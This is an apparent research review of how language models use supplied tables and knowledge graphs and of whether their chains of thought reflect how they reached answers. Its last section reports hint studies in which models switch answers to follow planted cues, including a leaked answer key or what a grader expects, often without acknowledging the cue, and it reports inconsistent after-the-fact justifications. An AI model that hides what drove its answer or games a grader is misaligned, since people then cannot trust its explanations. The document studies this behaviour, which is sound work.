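Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, measured errors of this kind with ContraTable, a benchmark made from a football database. One version of the database contains real facts, and the other keeps the same tables and keys but changes selected values, including capitals, stadiums, players' citizenships and dates of birth. The benchmark has 214 matched pairs of questions, with one question in each pair for each version, and a program computes the correct answers from the tables.

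The questions have three levels. The 61 lookup questions require a model to read one row of one table. The 79 join questions require it to follow keys between tables, as in the invented example. The 74 temporal questions require it to first work out which rows matter, for instance by finding a player's latest transfer before a given date.

The prompt contained every row needed for the answer, some irrelevant rows, and instructions to use only the supplied tables and give a short answer with a brief explanation. GPT-4o graded the whole response, so a right answer with a contradictory explanation could fail. The table gives accuracy on the original data and then on the altered data for four of the ten models.

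| Model | Lookup | Joins | Temporal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98.4% → 100% | 94.9% → 88.6% | 94.6% → 89.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% → 100% | 94.9% → 84.8% | 77.0% → 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.4% → 96.7% | 89.9% → 69.6% | 66.2% → 55.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.5% → 68.9% | 78.5% → 35.4% | 40.5% → 31.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini answered every lookup question correctly with both the original and the altered data. The gap in its accuracy between the two was 10.13 points for joins and 18.92 for temporal reasoning. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had a gap of only about 5 points on the temporal questions. The samples are small, so the 18.92-point gap amounts to 14 questions and the 5-point gap to 4.

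Wang and Liu conclude that models follow the tables less faithfully as the reasoning becomes harder. Their results support this for the move from lookup to joins, where the gap grew for seven of the ten models, but not for the move from joins to temporal reasoning, since only GPT-5.4-Mini had its largest gap on the temporal questions. Weak models already got many temporal questions wrong on the original data, so their accuracy had less room to drop. The altered database also kept the real transfer and match records, so some temporal questions may have depended less on the changed values.

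ContraTable did not use chain-of-thought prompts or voting. It also did not test the models on the same questions without the table, which would have shown which facts each model could recall. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from recall rather than other mistakes. Recall does explain at least some of the errors. Wang and Liu read the explanations for answers that changed between the two versions, and in many of them the model justified its answer with real-world knowledge.

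### Adding written steps to altered tables

In 2025, Kulkarni and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting on altered tables. Their benchmark, TempTabQA-C, contains questions about athletes' medals, such as how old a swimmer was when he last won an Olympic silver. The table compares three methods. In the first, the model received a fixed set of examples in the prompt. In the second, it was asked for a chain of thought. In the third, it saw only the column names and types, and wrote an SQL query for a program to run.

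| Model and method | Original data | Altered data | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fixed examples | 56.57% | 42.35% | 14.22 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 69.90% | 48.50% | 21.40 |
| GPT-4o, query | 71.63% | 68.67% | 2.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, fixed examples | 52.91% | 39.92% | 12.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, chain of thought | 66.46% | 55.75% | 10.71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, query | 65.29% | 65.13% | 0.16 |

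Chain-of-thought prompting improved both models on both the original and the altered tables. GPT-4o gained 13.3 points on the original tables but only 6.2 on the altered ones, so the gap between them widened. Reasoning steps can help a model find the right cells, but they can also help it recall medal results from its training, which is useful only when the table is accurate. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained slightly more on the altered tables. Because the two models showed opposite patterns, the experiment doesn't show that reasoning steps generally make grounding better or worse.

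The test had 578 original questions and 699 altered ones, so the two sets were not matched pairs, and the altered questions could have been harder for some other reason. The query results make this unlikely, because a model that never saw the stored values did almost equally well on both sets.

Table size had a similar effect. GPT-4o's accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 74.15% on small tables to 56.13% on large ones, while the query method's accuracy barely changed, from 73.92% to 72.86%. The "large" tables averaged only about 350 words, far smaller than many real database tables. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably handle such tables better.

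Written steps also help more with some kinds of table question than others. Maurya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting*, compared direct and chain-of-thought prompts for 17 models with at most 8 billion parameters. On numerical questions in the TableBench benchmark, the chain-of-thought prompt raised accuracy for 13 models. On fact-checking questions, it raised accuracy for 7 and lowered it for 8. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B improved from 13.35% to 37.03% on numerical questions and from 54.17% to 73.96% on fact checking. Llama 3 8B gained about 6 points on numerical questions but lost 26 on fact checking. This matches the general finding that written steps help most with calculation.

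### StructFact and the "not sure" answer

An older benchmark seemed to show that writing out steps makes many models worse at using tables. In *Reasoning Factual Knowledge in Structured Data with Large Language Models*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on StructFact, a set of 8,340 questions about tables and lists from Wikipedia. A model could answer "Yes", "No" or "Not Sure Enough". Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven had also been trained to follow instructions.

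The table gives results for six of the models, first without reasoning steps and then with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on three kinds of question: those where the answer is yes, those where it is no, and those where the evidence is insufficient.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B (base) | 31.8% → 49.4% | 23.1% → 39.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B (base) | 22.7% → 42.8% | 15.0% → 32.5% |
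| Llama 3 8B (base) | 29.7% → 27.7% | 20.7% → 19.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62.9% → 43.0% | 39.5% → 39.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% → 54.2% | 47.0% → 46.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 62.5% → 53.3% | 48.0% → 48.1% |

Steps helped two of the base models. They also helped the third when the prompt included examples, raising its accuracy from 32.1% to 55.6%. All seven instruction-tuned models became less accurate when the prompt had no examples. (For GPT-4-turbo, an appendix puts the score without steps at 60.7% instead of 62.5%, which makes the drop a little smaller.)

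More "not sure" answers probably explain most of this drop. The evidence was insufficient for only 260 questions (3%), so a model that says "not sure" more often will usually lose accuracy. It will also do better on those 260 questions, which count for a third of balanced accuracy. This would explain why accuracy fell while balanced accuracy stayed almost the same. If GPT-4o-mini lost equal accuracy on the yes and no questions, its two scores imply that it lost about 7 points on each and gained about 13 on the insufficient-evidence questions. Its precision also rose from 68.0% to 70.3%, so its remaining definite answers were right slightly more often.

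Step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to answer "not sure", as it did on a question about whether the Khotan Mosque dates from 1870 and stands in Khotan, Xinjiang. The table gives the date but lists the location only as China. GPT-4-turbo noted in its chain of thought that the city was missing and answered "not sure", which was marked wrong because the answer key had "yes". The city is easy to guess from the mosque's name, but it isn't in the table. The lower score here came from following the evidence more strictly than the key required.

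GPT-4o-mini's results elsewhere support this explanation, because they show that the model could use written steps to answer questions about tables. When Wang, Gan and colleagues asked it for a chain of thought, its accuracy rose from 73.5% to 90.5% on TabFact, which allows only true or false, and from 52.6% to 72.4% on WikiTableQuestions, which requires a specific answer. TabFact is also one of the sources from which Huang and colleagues built StructFact. However, the two studies used different prompts, and StructFact limited chains to 512 tokens, which may have cut some of them short.

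StructFact's accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because "Yes" was the right answer to 62.3% of the questions. A program that always answered "Yes" would have matched GPT-4-turbo's best accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would have been 33.3%, compared with 48.0% for GPT-4-turbo.

Huang and colleagues also tried self-consistency on four instruction-tuned models, and it made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini scored 60.80% with single answers and 60.83% with voting. Qwen2-7B Instruct gained the most, about a third of a percentage point. The votes seem to have combined short direct answers, since the scores closely match the models' scores without reasoning steps, not their scores with them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about voting over written chains. It also used unaltered facts, while ContraTable and TempTabQA-C altered the facts but did not try voting.

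### Taking the table away

Huang and colleagues ran two further tests on GPT-4o-mini that help separate reading the data from recalling facts. In one, they shuffled the rows and columns of the tables and the items in the lists. In the other, they removed the data and asked the model to rely on what it knew. The table gives the model's accuracy on StructFact's five tasks when it answered without writing out steps.

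| Task | Original data | Shuffled data | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.5% | 54.8% | 25.8% |
| Times and places | 60.1% | 56.3% | 50.0% |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 58.0% | 53.9% | 57.9% |
| Irregular table layouts | 67.4% | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| Tables combined with text | 62.1% | 57.3% | 59.1% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy on every task, although it left the facts unchanged. The loss was largest for arithmetic, at almost 8 points.

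Removing the data made arithmetic scores collapse, since few models remember the figures in a particular Wikipedia table. Scores on multi-hop questions, which combine several pieces of evidence, hardly changed, and GPT-4o-mini did better on them with no data than with shuffled data. A score of 58% on such questions is therefore not evidence that the model used the table, because it could score the same without one.

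A benchmark that combined altered table values with a baseline without the table could show whether a model fails because it relies on memory instead of the table or because it can't follow the join.

### Newer models on longer chains of evidence

*Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 14 models on questions that combine a table, a text and a small knowledge graph. The researchers changed one fact in each source so that the changes formed a chain. The altered table cell leads to a passage, an altered name in the passage leads to the graph, and an altered link in the graph leads to the answer. Other questions follow the chain in the opposite direction. The data for each question averages about 8,200 tokens, far more than in TempTabQA-C.

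The models also had to write out the chain, and the researchers scored how well the names in it matched the correct ones. The table gives averages over the six possible orders of the three sources.

| Model | Correct answers | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.0% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.2% | 65.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 78.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 52.5% |
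| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% | 20.5% |

The best models followed the altered evidence to the right answer about 85% of the time, which would be hard to do from memory. All 14 models scored lower on the chain than on the answer. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash named the wrong entity in the middle of its chain but still gave the right answer. A model may do this because it found the last link directly, or because it reasoned correctly but reported the steps badly. Chain accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so Grok-4.3's low score doesn't prove that it guessed its answers.

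These questions have no unaltered versions, so the wrong answers could come from recall, a misread table or a missed step in the reasoning. The order of the sources also affected the results. GPT-4.1 Mini answered 69.2% of the questions correctly when the text came first and the table last, and 75.0% when the graph came first and the text last. o3's scores varied by no more than 2.4 points across the different orders.

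Chu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on similar questions. Two existing training methods raised its accuracy from 49.3% to about 88%, and their own method, which also changes how the model processes the three sources, reached 90.7%. A small model can therefore learn to follow altered evidence better than GPT-5 did without such training. But the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would also follow altered evidence from an unfamiliar database.

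## What happens when the evidence is a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph records links between facts explicitly, so a program can check a chain of thought against it one step at a time. Researchers who did this found many right answers whose written steps did not form a path through the graph. Some of these mismatches come from bad reasoning, and the rest come from strict matching rules and facts missing from the graph.

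### A question as a path

The invented football tables, with Porto as Portugal's capital, turn into triples such as these:

- (Davi Orrel, plays for, Vale Norte)
- (Vale Norte, plays in, Portugal)
- (Portugal, has capital, Porto)

The capital of the country where Davi Orrel's club plays is three links, or hops, away from the player, which makes this a multi-hop question. Its path is

Davi Orrel → Vale Norte → Portugal → Porto.

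A chain of thought follows a valid path if every step matches a triple in the graph, every step starts from the entity where the previous one ended, and the last step ends at the answer.

The final entity doesn't show whether a model did this. A model that placed Davi Orrel at a different Portuguese club would still answer Porto, and so would one that guessed Portugal from the player's name. If the facts are unaltered, a model could also recall the answer and write plausible steps leading to it.

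### Searching a graph one link at a time

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting methods with a search through Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy on three sets of questions about facts in Freebase. CWQ and GrailQA contain many multi-hop questions.

| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no graph | 37.6% | 63.3% | 29.4% |
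| Chain of thought, no graph | 38.8% | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Self-consistency, no graph | 45.4% | 61.1% | 29.6% |
| Graph search | 57.1% | 76.2% | 68.7% |

(The paper also gives 58.9% for graph search on CWQ, because two of its tables swap the scores of two versions of the method.)

Without the graph, the CWQ and WebQSP questions test ChatGPT's recall. Chain-of-thought prompting changed the scores by little more than a point. Self-consistency helped on CWQ, apparently because sampling several chains recovered answers that a single chain missed, but it did not help on WebQSP.

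The graph search works as follows:

1. The model picks out the entities named in the question, such as Canberra.
2. A program lists every relation attached to that entity, and the model keeps up to three that look relevant, such as "capital of", "country" and "territory".
3. The program fetches the entities at the other end of those relations, here Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and the model keeps up to three paths.
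4. The model judges whether these paths contain enough information. If they do, it answers from them. If not, the search continues from the new entities, for at most three hops.
5. If three hops are not enough, the model answers from its parametric knowledge.

This search takes up to 22 calls to the model per question. Keeping several paths matters a great deal. In a test on 1,000 questions from each dataset, a search that kept only the best path at each hop scored 30.1% on CWQ and 46.1% on WebQSP, worse than chain-of-thought prompting with no graph, because after one wrong choice the model had no other path to follow.

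Even the full search doesn't guarantee a grounded answer. In the Canberra example, the question concerned Australia's majority party, which the graph did not record. The search found the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the model supplied his party from memory. Sun and colleagues found that roughly 20% of the correct answers relied only on the model's stored knowledge, and about 7% combined that knowledge with the graph.

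Sun and colleagues also compared the relations in the search paths with those in the benchmarks' reference queries. For about 30% of correct answers, the two sets of relations were identical, and for about 21% they had no relations in common. They take the 21% as a sign that the search found new routes to the answer. Some of these could equally be cases where the search followed the wrong path and the model produced the answer from its training.

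These 2023 results come from models that are now far behind current ones. The comparison is still a useful baseline because it shows how little the two prompting methods could do when the model lacked a necessary fact.

### Right answers without valid paths

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) graded the reasoning steps as well as the answers. They asked six models 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA, all with at least two hops. The models wrote numbered steps from memory, without seeing the graph, and a program then tried to match each step to a triple in it.

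The program first turned every triple into a short sentence and converted the sentences and steps into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each step it retrieved the ten most similar triples and scored them with

score = (s + h + t) / 3,

where s is the similarity between the step and the triple, and h and t measure how fully the step contains the names of the triple's two entities. A step counted as a factual error if its best score was below 0.7. Suppose a step has a similarity of 0.8 to a triple and contains the first entity's full name (h = 1) but little of the second's (t = 0.2). Its score is 2.0 / 3, or about 0.67, so it fails. If all the steps passed, the program checked that they joined up and ended at the right answer.

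The table gives F1 scores for four of the models. F1 combines accuracy on the questions a model attempted with accuracy on all the questions.

| Model | CWQ, right answer | CWQ, valid path | GrailQA, right answer | GrailQA, valid path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

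Across all six models, the average gap between answer and path scores was 15.8 points on CWQ and 16.4 on GrailQA. On GrailQA, the program accepted the path for fewer than a fifth of ChatGPT's correct answers.

One such answer concerned the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was used. ChatGPT wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil was the country where the cruzado was used, and correctly answered "Brazilian real". Both steps match the same triple, and neither connects Brazil to the real.

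The program was stricter than human judges. Two doctoral students judged 100 of ChatGPT's CWQ responses. The program accepted only 84% of the chains they considered valid, though they agreed with 95% of its acceptances. Across all CWQ questions, 48.2% of ChatGPT's answers were right and the program accepted 35.9% of its chains. If the error rates from the sample hold throughout, about 41% of the chains were valid, and the gap between right answers and valid chains shrinks from 12 points to about 7. Nobody made the same check on GrailQA, where the path scores are so low that a matching problem seems likely.

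Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. This roughly fits the results on GrailQA, where the gap was 12 to 14 points for the 7-billion-parameter models and nearly 20 for ChatGPT, but on CWQ, ChatGPT's gap was smaller than that of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They also report that self-consistency improved both scores. For ChatGPT on CWQ, the answer score rose from 49.9 to 51.7 and the path score from 37.1 to 40.7. However, each self-consistency score is the best among four samples rather than the result of a vote, so the scores don't show whether a majority would choose a chain with a valid path.

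The models were much better at recognising valid paths than at writing them. Given a question, its answer and a path that was either valid or deliberately made invalid, ChatGPT judged 90% of the paths correctly. Asking the models to write out their steps before judging helped all six slightly when the prompt had no examples. When the prompt had examples, writing out the steps made five of the six less accurate, and Vicuna's accuracy fell from 85% to 67%.

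Nguyen and colleagues call a chain of thought "faithful" if it follows a valid path in the knowledge graph. The term usually also requires the chain to reflect how the model reached its answer, which a match with the graph can't establish.

### Altered graphs and the order of the evidence

Because the models in that test worked from memory, a bad step could come from a missing fact or from bad reasoning. TKFQA, the benchmark of altered tables, texts and graphs from Chu and colleagues, rules out missing facts by supplying all the evidence in the prompt. Its 10,130 questions come from 5,065 altered chains, and the 14 models answered the 1,012 questions set aside for testing.

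The order of the three sources usually affected the chain more than it affected the answer. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the six possible orders.

| Model | Correct answers | Chain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 83.9–86.3% | 79.1–80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2–83.4% | 69.2–75.1% |
| o4-mini | 80.3–84.3% | 68.2–72.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.0–80.4% | 64.0–68.6% |
| Grok-4.3 | 77.8–79.9% | 31.0–41.3% |
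| GPT-5 | 75.4–77.8% | 50.8–54.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 69.2–75.0% | 27.9–38.5% |

When the order of the evidence changed but the facts stayed the same, Grok-4.3's answer accuracy varied by about 2 points and its chain accuracy by about 10. Chain accuracy varied more than answer accuracy for 12 of the 14 models. Nine models wrote their most accurate chains when the graph came first, the text second and the table last. Chu and colleagues do not explain this pattern.

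The two scores come from different prompts, one for the answer alone and the other for both the answer and the chain. A low chain score therefore doesn't show that the model reached a particular right answer through wrong steps.

Chain accuracy can also penalise a model that followed the evidence, as when DeepSeek-V4-Flash named a wrong entity but answered correctly. The question was which country the winner of an Olympic event competed for. Its reference chain runs from the men's pole vault to the athlete Bill Graber to Saint Lucia, the altered value in the graph. The model lost credit for giving Chuhei Nambu, an athlete named in the question, as its first entity, but its next step correctly identified the pole vault. This looks more like a mistake in filling out the required format than a failure to follow the sources.

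GPT-5 made a real error on the same question. It wrote that the graph gave Graber's country as the United States, then returned "Bill Graber" as the final answer. Even with an altered graph, we can't tell whether GPT-5 recalled this familiar value or copied it from the question, which describes the winner as representing the United States.

### A graph built from the model's own steps

If several chains contain different mistakes, a program could vote on the steps instead of the answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, called CRAFT, in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*. They first tested whether wrong steps arise because a model is unsure of the answer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, giving four models the correct answer made no significant difference to how well they spotted errors in solutions. It also lowered the quality of the steps they wrote themselves on GSM8K.

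CRAFT samples five chains and removes steps whose wording is unusual. A model then turns each chain into a graph, with steps as nodes and links showing which step leads to which. CRAFT merges the five graphs, removes weakly supported links, and has the model write a new chain by following what remains.

With GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, this raised accuracy on the ProofWriter logic puzzles to 96.2%, compared with 84.6% for a single chain and 87.0% for self-consistency. CRAFT beat all twelve rival methods in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. But much of the gain did not require agreement between chains. On ProofWriter, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 61.0% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, 85.4% with CRAFT using just one chain, and 87.4% with CRAFT using five. Reorganising and rewriting the steps seems to have mattered more there than comparing chains.

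CRAFT's graph contains no outside facts. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that consensus does not guarantee correctness and that the method can amplify an error that many chains share. They tested it only on logic and mathematics problems, which contain the information the model needs.

The football question illustrates a problem that could arise elsewhere. Suppose four chains recall Lisbon and one reads Porto from the data. CRAFT weights each link by summing its scores, each between 0 and 1, and dividing by the number of chains. A link that occurs in only one of five chains can therefore have a weight of at most 0.2. Because CRAFT removes links below 0.3, the model would write the final chain without the only step that came from the data.

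### When the graph lacks a true fact

Checking a chain of thought against a knowledge graph seems to assume that the graph is complete. Real graphs are incomplete, so a step without a matching triple may still be true. Nguyen and colleagues state this assumption, and their set-up makes it harder to meet. To save space, they searched only the parts of Freebase that the benchmarks' reference queries return, so a true step along a different route could easily have no match.

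A reasoning step that is missing from the supplied graph is ungrounded even when it is true, so its absence matters when checking whether an answer rests on the graph but proves little about whether the step is true. A conflicting triple is stronger evidence that a step is false, but only for relations that allow a single value. For example, a triple that gives Porto as Portugal's capital contradicts a step that gives Lisbon, but a triple that lists Greek as a language of Greece doesn't contradict a step that lists another, because a country can have several languages.

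Graphs can also be out of date. Sun and colleagues describe a search that gave the wrong name for a baseball team's training stadium because one triple was outdated. The search had recorded its path, so a user could find that triple and correct it.

Searching ordinary text often fails to confirm a fact missing from a knowledge graph. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested this in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* by deleting 20% or 40% of the important triples from the graphs for CWQ and WebQSP. Because they knew which facts were missing, they could check whether the links a question-answering system proposed as replacements were correct. Between 76% and 96% of the correct links had no supporting passage in the text collection, often because no single passage mentioned both entities.

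The same experiment gives little reason to trust links that a model fills in from memory. When an existing method accepted every link the model proposed, only 3% to 14% matched a deleted fact. Kang and colleagues built an alternative that accepts a link only if it finds support in text. This raised the share to between 15% and 21%, with no detectable loss of accuracy in the final answers. But textual support was a poor guide to whether a link was true, since 24% to 50% of the rejected links were correct. That is a higher share than among the accepted links, although the two figures may not use the same matching rule.

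Kang and colleagues found that 95% to 97% of correct answers did not depend on any unsupported link. *MissDiag* (2026) compared several kinds of graph-based system and found that losing evidence next to the answer lowered scores most consistently. A stronger model does not remove the problem of missing facts. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) presents a method that infers missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph, and its advantage persisted across several language models.

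In *STRESSEVAL*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from bad reasoning in more recent models. They had GPT-5.2 answer CWQ questions with chain-of-thought prompting and a graph in the prompt. From 1,200 questions they collected 64 failures in which the graph contained enough information, so such failures were fairly rare. From 400 questions they collected 114 failures in which the graph lacked a necessary fact.

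They then generated harder questions from these failures and gave them to ten models. When the graph was sufficient, the models scored between 44% and 55%. When a fact was missing, they scored between 2% and 34%, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 49.6% to 10.0%. The scores are low by design, since every question was derived from one that GPT-5.2 got wrong. To answer correctly when a fact was missing, a model also had to draw on something outside the graph. Models got no credit for noticing the gap and declining to answer, which is what someone relying on the graph would want.

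## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A chain of thought often shows part of how a model reached its answer, but it can leave out the factor that decided it. Checking the steps against a table or a knowledge graph doesn't reveal such omissions, because a model can write true steps that had no effect on its answer. Researchers instead change something in the prompt or the chain and see whether the answer changes too. The results differ greatly between models, tasks and kinds of test.

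### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers compare a model's answers with and without a hint that points to another option. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switches to that option in which the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They reordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' chains of thought never mentioned the pattern and justified the wrong answers in detail.

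Those models had no built-in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this design to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with 41,832 runs. The chains acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switched answers, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied with the kind of hint, but the number of parameters predicted it poorly.

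| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A metadata tag lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this | 3,232 | 79.4% |

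(The sixth hint put the target option first in the list. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these figures.)

Young counted every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. Some switches may have happened by chance, and these would lower the acknowledgement rate most for hints that rarely worked, such as the first in the table.

The rates also depend heavily on the judging method. Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the chain relied on the hint. A second method first searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, compared with 53.9% for that hint under the stricter Claude Sonnet 4. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, almost twice its rate in the 2025 study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates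 to the model and different judging criteria, so the increase isn't evidence that chains became more faithful.

A user who reads only a model's final response will usually not learn about the hint. Keyword searches found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress their acknowledgement of the hint, but a final response may be too brief to repeat much of the reasoning.

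### Cutting and corrupting the chain

A chain of thought can mention a hint and still have no effect on the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for such an effect by editing the chains of a 175-billion-parameter model. They cut chains short after each sentence, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Researchers have since applied this method to medical reasoning.

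In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's chain of thought but left the question unchanged. The model continued from the false figure, calculated 6%, and chose 4.67% from the list of options. Its answer depended on the chain, as faithfulness requires, but the chain no longer matched the evidence in the question.

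The table gives results for five of the eight tasks. The middle columns show roughly how often an edit changed the answer, averaged over different places in the chain.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without and with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | 68% → 71% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 7% | 15% | 82% → 84% |
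| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | 96% → 96% |

On the science questions, the model could usually answer without a chain, so editing the chain rarely changed the answer. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate test with sums, the chain influenced the answer less when the model was larger or the sum was easier, probably because a model relies less on a chain when it can already solve the problem directly.

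These results are from 2023, but the same explanation fits the large losses He and colleagues saw when they erased newer models' chains of thought on competition mathematics.

Editing the chain can't show what led the model to write it. A hint could steer the model towards arguments that determine the answer, without ever appearing in the chain.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

Prompts rarely contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, and then whether the salt flat is south of the river. The river is in India and the salt flat is in Argentina, so the answers should be no and yes.

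The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 samples, and in one of them it correctly reasoned from the hemispheres. It also answered no to the second question in 126 of 200 samples, and in one of those it argued that "south of" has no meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might persuade someone who saw only that one, but together they show that the model didn't apply the same rule to both questions.

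The full test had 4,834 pairs of questions about matters such as locations and release dates, and 15 models answered each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. The model leaned towards yes or towards no across all questions of that type.
3. The less accurate question was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

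GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget had 0.04%, or two pairs. These rates are much lower than the share of hints that models fail to acknowledge, partly because the hint test covers only answers that a hint has already changed, whereas this test includes thousands of pairs that the model had no difficulty answering.

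In many unfaithful pairs, the model changed the facts as well as the argument. It might give a film one release date in answering the first question and another in answering the second, with each date supporting the same yes or no. For a typical model, about half of the unfaithful pairs showed only this pattern.

Alternatively, the order of the names may affect which date the model recalls, and the written reasoning may then accurately show how the model got from that date to its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but consider a bias towards one answer more likely, partly because they could detect some of it in the model's internal activations before the reasoning began. In a further 18% of unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which differences in recall can't explain.

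When the researchers raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly. With the smaller budget, the model gave at least one response without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of questions, often because it lacked information. With the larger budget, this fell to 6.5%, but the model invented reasons for some of the additional answers.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chains are more useful for discounting answers than for certifying them. A false date or a contradiction in a chain is a good reason to distrust the answer, but even when a chain is plausible, an equally plausible one could support the opposite conclusion.

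### Through the chain or around it

These tests look for different failures, and Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, place them in one framework. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the chain, P → C → A. In unfaithful reasoning, some of its influence takes a shortcut around the chain, P → A. A faithful chain has to meet three conditions:

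- **Sufficiency:** the chain contains enough information to determine the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H measures the uncertainty that remains about A once C is known.
- **Completeness:** once the chain is known, the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I measures the information that P adds about A.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

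Suppose a model writes the same chain whether or not its prompt contains a hint, but answers B with the hint and A without it. If half the prompts contain the hint, someone who reads only the chain has a 50% chance of guessing the answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. Reading the prompt as well removes that uncertainty, so I(P; A | C) is 1 bit and the chain is incomplete.

Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and measuring how uncertain it is about the answer. For the other two conditions, they calculate how strongly small changes to the prompt or the chain would affect the answer. They checked these measures on graduate-level questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judge models classified Qwen3-8B as acknowledging the hint in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 in 54.3%. The measures ranked the two models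 in the same order, but another measure of necessity, based on hiding the chain from the model, ranked them in the opposite order. Comparing two models is a weak test, since a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time.

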